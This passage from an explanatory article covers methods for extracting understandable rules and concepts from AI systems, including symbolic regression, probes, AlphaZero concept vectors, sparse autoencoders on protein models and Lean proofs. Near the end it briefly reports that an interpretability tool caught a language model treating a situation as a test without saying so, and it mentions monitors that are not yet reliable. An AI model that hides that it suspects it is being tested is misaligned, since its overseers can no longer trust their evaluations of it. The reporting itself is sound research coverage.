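Matching all three examples was weak evidence that a program was right in general. Twelve programs matched them, but only six were right at the next size. Those six were also right at the larger sizes that the group tested. A single new case therefore separated the right rules from the wrong ones in this experiment, and running it took almost no compute. The group could check the programs this way because it knew what the larger states should be.

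### Other searches for rules in 2026

Programs can also help search a large family of candidates. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for quantum error-correction codes, which protect the fragile information in a quantum computer. Language models edited Python programs that generate such codes. The system screened roughly 200,000 codes over about 1,650 rounds and 140 hours of computing, with language-model costs of about $400. It found 465 distinct candidates, according to IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* The catalogue is useful to engineers, but someone would still have to find out what the good codes have in common.

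*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth got a single general rule from Claude Opus 4.6 for dividing the arrows of a certain network into closed tours, each of which visits every point exactly once. The rule is in closed form, meaning that it states directly which arrows belong to which tour. A person can try to prove that such a rule works for every network size it covers, which a table of tours for a few sizes wouldn't allow.

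In other work, researchers work out the rule themselves by studying a trained model. Huang, Jackson and Lee trained a neural network on pairs of Dyck paths, which are Dyck words drawn as zigzag lines. They studied which parts of the input the network gave most weight to, and used the patterns to develop a new algorithm. This can help when the pattern shows up only in more data than a person can look through.

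### When readable code explains a result

Readable code can still leave out why it works. The polygon program contains the formula 360/N but doesn't explain it. The formula works because anyone who walks once around a polygon and ends up facing the way they started has turned through one full circle. Someone who understands this can also draw a five-pointed star. Walking around the star takes two full turns, so the turn at each point is 720/5 = 144 degrees. The original program can't draw the star for any whole number N.

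A good test is therefore to change something that isn't an input to the program. The program for the Kakeya construction accepts any suitable prime, but it works only in three dimensions. Completing the square also works in four dimensions, where there are three unknowns instead of two. The set can then have three conditions, each of which about half of the points satisfy, so it should contain about an eighth of all the points. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction does.

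That argument doesn't give the exact size. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof connected the size of AlphaEvolve's set to elliptic curves. The number of points on such a curve varies irregularly from one prime to the next, which explains why no simple polynomial gives the exact size of the set. Someone could run the program for hundreds of primes and see the irregularity without learning its cause. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof to put into Lean, so the researchers checked it by hand.

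In other cases, the code is clear enough that a reader can explain in a sentence why it works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible while placing each item as it arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. The rules that FunSearch found do this only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise, they usually choose a bin with more room.

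Suppose that no item is smaller than 20, an item of size 30 arrives, and two bins have 40 and 70 units of space left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which is too small for any later item. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second, which leaves 40 units in each bin. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The rule would probably help less if many tiny items arrived, because they could fill the small gaps that best fit leaves.

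## Turning a network's predictions into an equation

FunSearch's bin-packing rule is a few lines of code, so a reader can work out what it does. When a search instead produces a trained network that predicts well, the reader has only a very large set of numbers. One option is to look for a short formula that gives the same answers as the network. This method, called *symbolic regression*, also works directly on measurements.

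### How the search for a formula works

Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as the straight line y = mx + c, and adjusts m and c to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely available program for symbolic regression.

PySR stores each formula as a tree. For a × √a, the multiplication sits at the top and has two branches. One ends in a, and the other passes through a square root to a second a. That makes four nodes, and PySR normally uses the number of nodes as its measure of complexity. The search goes like this:

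1. Create many random short formulas, by default 40 populations of 1,000 each.
2. Draw a few formulas at random from one population and compare how well they fit the data. The best one usually wins, though PySR marks down formulas of a length that is already common.
3. Copy the winner and change it. A mutation alters one part of the tree, for instance by turning a plus into a minus. A crossover swaps branches between two trees.
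4. Replace the oldest formula in the population with the new one. Replacing the worst would make the population settle too early on one type of formula.
5. Every so often, simplify the formulas, tune their constants and let the populations exchange members.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, a × a − a × a equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into a × a − a × b.

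The search returns the most accurate formula it found at each length, and someone has to choose among them. The longest will usually fit best, partly because it can also fit the noise. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) chose the formula that gave the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity.

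### Kepler's law from five planets

Johannes Kepler found his third law by hand, from about thirty years of naked-eye observations by Tycho Brahe. Here are modern figures for five planets, with distances from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance and periods in years.

| Planet | Distance a | Period T |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
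| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 |

If we assume that T is some power of a, we can find the exponent from two planets. Jupiter is 13.4 times as far from the Sun as Mercury and takes 49.2 times as long to complete an orbit, so the exponent is ln 49.2 / ln 13.4, or 1.50.

Symbolic regression doesn't need the assumption. Suppose that it may use constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication and square roots. Four of the formulas it could return are:

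| Formula for T | Nodes | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2.28 × a | 3 | 0.91 |
| a × √a | 4 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9995 × a × √a | 6 | 0.0004 |

Going from the first formula to the second lowers the logarithm of the error by about 0.2 per node. The next step lowers it by 6.5 for a single node, and the last by only 0.6 per node. The rule therefore picks a × √a, which is Kepler's law, T² = a³. For Neptune, which astronomers discovered more than two centuries after Kepler published, the distance is 30.07 and the formula correctly gives 165 years. A straight line through Venus and Jupiter would give 74.

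Nothing in the formula explains why the exponent is 3/2. Isaac Newton's theory does, and for a circular orbit the argument is short. The Sun, of mass M, pulls on a planet of mass m with a force GMm/a². Keeping the planet on a circle takes a force of 4π²ma/T². Setting the two equal gives

T² = 4π²a³/(GM).

Two of the three powers of a come from gravity, and the third comes from circular motion. Someone who knows this can work out how T would depend on a if gravity were different. For example, if gravity weakened as 1/a instead of 1/a², T would be proportional to a.

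The derivation also shows where Kepler's formula stops working. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at a distance of 0.00282, for which a × √a gives a period of 1.3 hours. Io actually takes about 42 hours because M is the mass of Jupiter, which is 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. This makes the period √1047, or about 32, times as long.

The formula a × √a is slightly off for Jupiter because Jupiter also pulls on the Sun. Including this pull in Newton's theory changes M to M + m, which shortens Jupiter's predicted period by about 0.006 years, almost exactly the error in a × √a. The factor of 0.9995 in the longest formula comes from this effect. That formula fits the data better, but it is a worse law because it applies the factor to all five planets, and the other four are far too light to need it.

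A formula can be a good clue even when nobody can explain why it works. Cranmer gives two examples that began as formulas fitted to data: Kepler's third law, which helped lead Newton to his theory of gravity, and Max Planck's radiation law, which inspired quantum mechanics.

### A formula for dark matter

Five planets with one input each are an easy case. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that PySR struggles when there are many inputs or the right formula is complicated. A network can help by splitting the problem into parts. Suppose the formula is one unknown function inside another, and finding either function takes a billion tries. Finding both at once could take a billion times a billion tries. If a network has already learned them as separate parts, fitting a formula to each takes two billion tries in total.

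Cranmer and colleagues used networks with this kind of structure. One part takes two objects at a time and produces a few numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each object, and another part turns the total into a prediction. If the objects attract one another, the messages could be the forces between them, but the training doesn't require that.

They tested this on simulated particles with known forces, and had to simplify the network's messages before a formula could describe them. With an inverse-square force in two dimensions, when each message could contain 100 numbers, the true force explained only 0.4% of the variation in the main message components. Adding a penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards zero raised this to 99%. For charged particles the penalty didn't help, but limiting messages to two numbers did.

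They then turned to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses and positions of its neighbours. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The trained network used only one number per message, and symbolic regression on its two parts gave this formula for the excess density δ:

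- δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)
- e = the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the Cs are constants. The team compared the new formula with a human-made one, which adds up all the mass within a fixed distance, about 60 million light years, and combines the total with M. The human-made formula's average error was 0.121, and the new formula's was 0.0882, or 27% lower. Some of the improvement may come from the extra constants, since the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the human-made one has three.

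Parts of the formula make sense. Heavy neighbours count for more than light ones, and a neighbour's influence fades with distance instead of stopping at a fixed edge. It is less clear why the halo's own mass is in the denominator. Kyle Cranmer, one of the co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the equation describes the data very well, "but it's lacking the story about how you get there". Astronomers were in a similar position with Kepler's law until Newton explained it.

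### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The people who found Kepler's law and the dark matter formula were looking for a formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn Newton's law just by learning to predict orbits.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planets don't move.

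To find out which law of gravity the network's behaviour implied, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on the planet. They then ran PySR on its predictions, giving it the true masses and distances as inputs. The correct formula would have been m₁m₂/r². They did this for five samples of simulated systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include the distance.

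PySR was not at fault. As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the most similar known cases. PySR then found the correct law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues may read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it made up a new law for each sample. The predictions all came from one network, and each run of PySR used only 1,000 of them. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it has found even when the predictions don't follow any short law, and in that case a different 1,000 points can easily lead to a different formula. The experiment is strong evidence that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they followed five other laws.

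### Two replies

In February 2026 two groups published explanations of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to how Vafa's team had encoded the positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

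Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates from a simpler set of orbits and varied how many past positions each network received. They then checked which quantities they could read from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

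current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

A network that is given only two positions can repeat the last step, but to predict more accurately it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network that is given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the most accurate predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that used Kepler's method.

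In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault, because training a network further to predict forces can destroy what it had already learned about them. They left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal activity. On systems unlike those in training, this recovered the inverse-square pattern, with correlations above 0.90 in their tests. Further training could lower the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard speed and distance and rely on the masses, which don't change along an orbit. That would explain why three of the five formulas did not include distance.

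The replies weaken the claim that a network trained on orbits contains no Newtonian mechanics. But both groups knew to look for a force, and a scientist studying a new phenomenon would not know that. A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its answers to new questions, and Vafa and colleagues set out to measure those answers. Settling the matter requires methods for looking inside the network.

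### A shortcut in a simulated fish

Neuroscientists face the same problem with models of the brain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that a network trained on recordings may predict how neurons fire without revealing what the circuit computes. In a real brain, it is hard to check whether the network has captured that computation, because nobody knows the full mechanism.

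Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore used a simulated zebrafish larva, whose circuit they knew completely. The fish sees moving stripes and responds by swimming or turning. A language model wrote and edited programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's brain, and a tree search selected which programs to develop further. The team scored each program by its prediction error on three stripe patterns and kept a fourth pattern back as a test.

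They ran the search twice, once with no information about the circuit and once with its wiring diagram. These are the results for the top-scoring program from each search:

| | Without the wiring diagram | With the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the connections between units | 8.33 | 0.26 |

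Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.14 is large. In the real circuit, one group of units processes motion signals from the eyes and passes them on to a second group. The unconstrained program made little use of this link and predicted the second group's activity mostly from that group's own recent activity. This worked for the three familiar patterns but failed on the fourth. Among the 50 best unconstrained programs, the median error on the new pattern was 0.008, so the program that the search ranked first did far worse than most of the others.

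The search had a lot of help finding the wiring diagram. The prompt described the order of the groups, which visual signal drives each unit in the first group, and how swimming affects them. It also stated that the second group doesn't depend on its own past, which ruled out the shortcut directly. The prompt left out the strengths of the connections and which ones excite or inhibit, but the search recovered both with good accuracy. The winning program still isn't a set of equations, because small neural networks do the calculations within each group. Someone could now try symbolic regression on those networks, one at a time.

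Another of the team's tests shows that prediction error can be misleading. They removed the visual input from the true circuit, leaving only past activity to predict from. The circuit then did worse than a crude baseline that assumes activity stays the same, because it falls silent without input. A search on recordings that left out the input would have rejected the correct mechanism.

### Keeping the network's errors out of the formula

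A formula lets people ask specific questions, such as why a halo's mass is in the denominator. Nobody could have asked that while the relationship was spread across a network.

But symbolic regression on a network's outputs copies the network, including its mistakes. Suppose a network learns the orbital periods of the planets out to Jupiter. Many networks continue in a straight line beyond their training data. If this one continued at the slope of Kepler's curve at Jupiter, it would predict a period of about 97 years for Neptune instead of 165. Someone who sampled its predictions out to Neptune would get a formula that bends at Jupiter, and might look for a physical reason for the bend.

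Sampling the network only where it had data is therefore safer, as is returning to the data once the form of the equation is known. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants in their dark matter formula to the original halos instead of the network's outputs, so that errors from the two rounds of fitting would not add up. Repeating the search on different samples also helps. In the orbit experiment, the control gave the same law five times, while the network gave a different one each time.

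The best check is to leave out a whole range of cases when training the network and fitting the formula. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it. This formula had the same form as the one from the original network.

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
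| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula fitted the halos in the training set less well than the network it came from, but it predicted unfamiliar halos much better. Much of what the formula does not reproduce from the network seems to have been true only of the training halos.

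## Finding the concepts a trained network uses

Symbolic regression works best when someone can list a few inputs, such as masses and distances, and a short law connects them to the answer. Chess positions and proteins don't come as short lists of such inputs. If a chess network has learned a concept like king safety, that concept exists only in the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between the input and the answer. Researchers have several ways to look for such concepts, some of which require knowing in advance which concept to look for.

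### Which inputs matter

*Attribution* methods measure how much each input affects the output. Gradient saliency, one of the simplest, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which shows how much the output changes when that input changes slightly.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, introduce the approach with an example about polyhedra. Suppose a network predicts a polyhedron's number of faces F from its number of vertices V, number of edges E, volume and surface area. Euler's formula gives the answer, F = E − V + 2. If the network had learned this formula, the derivative of its output would be 1 with respect to E, −1 with respect to V and 0 with respect to volume and surface area. Someone who saw those four derivatives could almost write down the formula.

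But suppose every solid in the training data had only triangular faces. Each triangle has three edges and each edge belongs to two triangles, so F = 2E/3. Combining this with Euler's formula gives F = 2V − 4. All three formulas fit the data perfectly, so one network could use edges and vertices, another only edges, and a third only vertices. Attribution would correctly identify the inputs each network uses. Testing the networks on a cube, which has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, would show that only the first is right about solids in general.

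*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) separates what data a model used from why it used them, and leaves the second question to people. Mengaldo warns that attributions made after training can be inaccurate, can differ for the same prediction, and may reflect correlations with no causal meaning. Scientists should therefore check that an attribution is accurate and reproducible before they try to explain it.

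### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies and colleagues, who included the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász, suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

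A network learned to predict the signature σ, an algebraic invariant of a knot, from a large set of geometric invariants. Gradient saliency, repeated over 10 retrainings, then picked out three inputs that describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. When this surface is unrolled into a flat plane, a trip around the short way (the meridian) is represented by a complex number μ, and a trip around the long way (the longitude) by a real number λ. The three inputs were the real part of μ, the imaginary part of μ, and λ. A second network that received only these three was almost as accurate, which is better evidence than the saliency scores alone that they were enough to predict σ.

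The network didn't supply a formula, but according to Google DeepMind (2021), the attributions guided Lackenby to a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. Geometrically, it describes a path that leaves the meridian at right angles and runs straight until it meets the meridian again. The path's displacement is one longitude minus the slope times the meridian. With made-up values μ = 1 + i and λ = 6, the ratio λ/μ is 3 − 3i, so the slope is 3. The displacement is then 6 − 3(1 + i) = 3 − 3i, which is at right angles to 1 + i.

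The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. The team's first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported it. It was false, and the team found counterexamples by building knots from braids of a particular form.

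To repair the conjecture, the team used another input that had scored well in the attribution, the injectivity radius. This is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. The theorem that they proved is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Halving the radius makes the limit eight times looser, so the braids can fall within it. The radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so the theorem still gives a useful limit for most knots. The team knew from their data that c must be at least 0.23392 and thought it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3.

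The network reduced a large set of possible relationships to a few worth studying. People chose the ratio, worked out what it meant, disproved their own conjecture and then proved the connection. Only the proof gives a reason for the connection.

Attribution can also point to something that isn't among the inputs. In a second problem, from representation theory, Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict certain polynomials from large graphs. The network was not given the types of the graphs' edges, but the parts of the graph with the highest saliency contained one type unusually often. This pattern led the mathematicians to find that each graph splits into a hypercube and a smaller graph of the same kind, and that one can calculate the polynomial from the two pieces.

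They proved this for one way of splitting the graph and conjectured that any split of the same kind would work. They checked about 3 million graphs, plus more than 130,000 larger ones, and found no exception. The first knot conjecture had also held on large datasets, so it made sense to leave this one as a conjecture until somebody proved it.

### Probing for ideas that people already have

The inputs to a chess network are mostly the squares that the pieces occupy, so a map of the important squares doesn't show why they matter. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) add that such maps can be impossible to falsify and don't easily reveal an idea that many positions share.

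A *linear probe* looks for an idea in the activations instead. Write the activations at one layer as a list of numbers z. The probe is a list of weights v of the same length, and its score for a position is

v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

People label many chess positions, for instance by whether White controls the centre, and a regression finds the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches the labels. If this sum also matches the labels of new positions, the activations contain that information in a simple form. Internò and colleagues used the same method to recover the inverse-square force from a network trained on orbits.

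AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in the program's network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.

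That drop could mean that the deeper layers discard the human concepts, store them in a form that a linear formula can't read, or use other concepts that nobody has labelled. A probe can't distinguish between these possibilities, because researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations along the direction v and see whether the network's moves change.

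Even then, a convincing result may mean little. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance and the analysis didn't correct for this. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Attribution, probes and even causal tests can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

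A probe can find a chess concept even in a network that hasn't been trained. Random weights scramble the information about the board but don't erase it, so a regression on thousands of activations can often still recover a simple fact about the position. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the trained network shows how much of the accuracy comes from training.

### Chess concepts that nobody had labelled

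Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, so they couldn't start from human labels. They started from AlphaZero's choices:

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Whatever decided these positions was something that the program had learned late in training.

2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search rated best and several that it rated worse. They then looked for a *concept vector* v whose score v · z is at least as high in the best line as in the others at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the vectors that meet these conditions, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero.

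3. They searched for other positions where the same vector separates the best line from a worse one. These positions serve as puzzles that illustrate the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

4. They tested whether the concept could be taught to a weaker network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was then tested on the rest.

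5. They checked whether the concept was new. They recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games, and found the main patterns in each set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it better than the human ones did, however many patterns they used.

As a control for the teaching test, another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than the copy that trained on the concept's puzzles. A small set of those puzzles could improve a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

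This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of those left, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both. The novelty filter compares a concept with recorded games rather than with what people know, so it could accept an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play.

One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster who tried it moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, lets Black attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. This seems to waste a move, but a few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

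That explains one puzzle well, but it is much harder to say what the puzzle has in common with others from the same vector. Schut and colleagues write that the concept seems to involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, both of which chess players have long tried to do. They admit that this description may not capture the concept fully. They also compared the vector with known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. So the method can collect examples of a concept even when no one can state it.

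The search also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations and that one concept explains each plan. It would miss ideas that the network represents in other ways, and might combine two ideas that often occur together into one vector.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

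| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If gains and losses had been equally likely, the chance of at least 8 gains in 10 changes would have been about 1 in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair given how few players took part.

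The grandmasters had no control group like the one for the networks, which is a bigger problem than the number of players. They may have learned the concepts, or just that the strange-looking move is often right in this test. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. Researchers could test this by having players study one concept and then solve puzzles on another. If the players improved just as much, learning the particular concept wouldn't explain the improvement.

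The players' comments suggest they were learning more than a trick. One explained that a quiet queen move protects a pawn, stops an enemy knight and prepares a pawn advance that is "not natural". But a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The published study doesn't include individual answers, so readers can't check how often a player's own move was nearly as good.

### Parts of molecules that predict an antibiotic

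In biology, a laboratory can test what a network seems to have learned. In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used attribution to look for new antibiotics. They measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

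They then looked for the part of each promising molecule that accounted for its score. A program pruned atoms and bonds from the molecule, searching for a small piece that the network would still score as active. Molecules that shared such a piece formed a candidate class of antibiotics.

The team tested 283 compounds and found active ones more often in these classes. One class worked against drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. Chemists could use the piece that molecules in a class share to identify related molecules that might be worth trying, whereas a plain ranking would have given them only a list of separate molecules. Other experiments are needed to find out how these compounds kill bacteria.

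### Sparse autoencoders and protein models

The antibiotic method finds parts of an input. Biologists would also like to know which concepts a model uses across thousands of inputs, including concepts they don't have labels for. Looking at single neurons often seemed hopeless because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

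A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that people train to take the first one's activations apart. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of *features* z, most of which are zero for any one input, and then rebuilds x from them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's fixed direction in the activations, and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations while keeping most features inactive. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, an autoencoder turns 320 activations into 10,240 features. The autoencoder for ESMC, a much larger protein model, turns 2,560 activations into 16,384 features and allows exactly 64 to be active for each amino acid in a protein. Because so few can be active at once, a feature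 is most useful if it represents something that recurs in many proteins.

Sparse autoencoders are appealing because nobody has to supply labels. Short functional patterns in proteins, called motifs, are slow to identify by experiment, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading catalogue contained only about 350 of them in 2025. A feature might correspond to a motif missing from the catalogue. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, says that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than supervised methods such as linear probes but offer a way to find new concepts.

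A feature comes without a name, so someone has to work out what it stands for. One way is to compare it with what biologists already know. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* looks for features that are more active inside known RNA-binding regions than outside them. Another way is to have a language model describe the feature from examples. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 ESMC features, assigning 2,984 to binding sites for small molecules and 1,189 to catalytic functions.

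Those descriptions are post-hoc explanations, and with so many features, some could easily fit by chance, as in the dead salmon study. If an unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to match some known pattern, about 16 of the 16,384 will match by luck. The Boltz-1 work therefore tests each description by using it to make predictions. For example, if a feature is described as "zinc-binding site", it should be active at zinc-binding sites in proteins that the describer hasn't seen, and mostly inactive elsewhere.

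A feature in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has been tested in this way. Evo 2's developers reported that feature 19746 was active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's own genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tried the feature on its own test genomes. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy signal or was active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A classifier built on the same model scored 0.680.

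So the feature does generalise to some extent, but its label is too simple. The test could also use existing annotations, because prophages were a known category. Testing a feature that stood for something unknown would require designing an experiment, as Wong and colleagues did with their molecules. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, is suitably cautious, describing its own sparse autoencoder as "an initial step" rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

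### Giving up on a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to go well beyond single features and explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

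Some researchers think the difficulty came partly from the tools. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that single neurons were understandable all along. An older image model had almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but he reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. If he is right, researchers could study the network directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder first. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in language models detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither result shows that the neurons of a chess or protein network are as easy to read.

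Lindsey regards translating activations into text as tractable. A person still has to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and similar tools, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

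The descriptions became more informative during training, and in one model they revealed signs that it was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers had to confirm their main cases with other methods, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or clear. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

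The method also depends on a model that can write. AlphaZero and the protein models can't, so someone would have to train a separate language model to describe their activations. That model would have to describe unfamiliar ideas in familiar words, but Schut and colleagues suspect a truly new chess concept may need a new word.

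## Turning a machine-checked proof into one people can follow

Unlike a trained network, whose reasoning is hidden in its activations, a formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. But the proof can have so many steps that nobody can say what the argument is.

In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics, and mathematicians are still working out why the proof works.

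### What Lean checks

At the core of Lean is a small program, the kernel, which knows a few rules of logic and accepts a theorem only if every step obeys them. This short Lean proof shows that the square of an even number is even:

```
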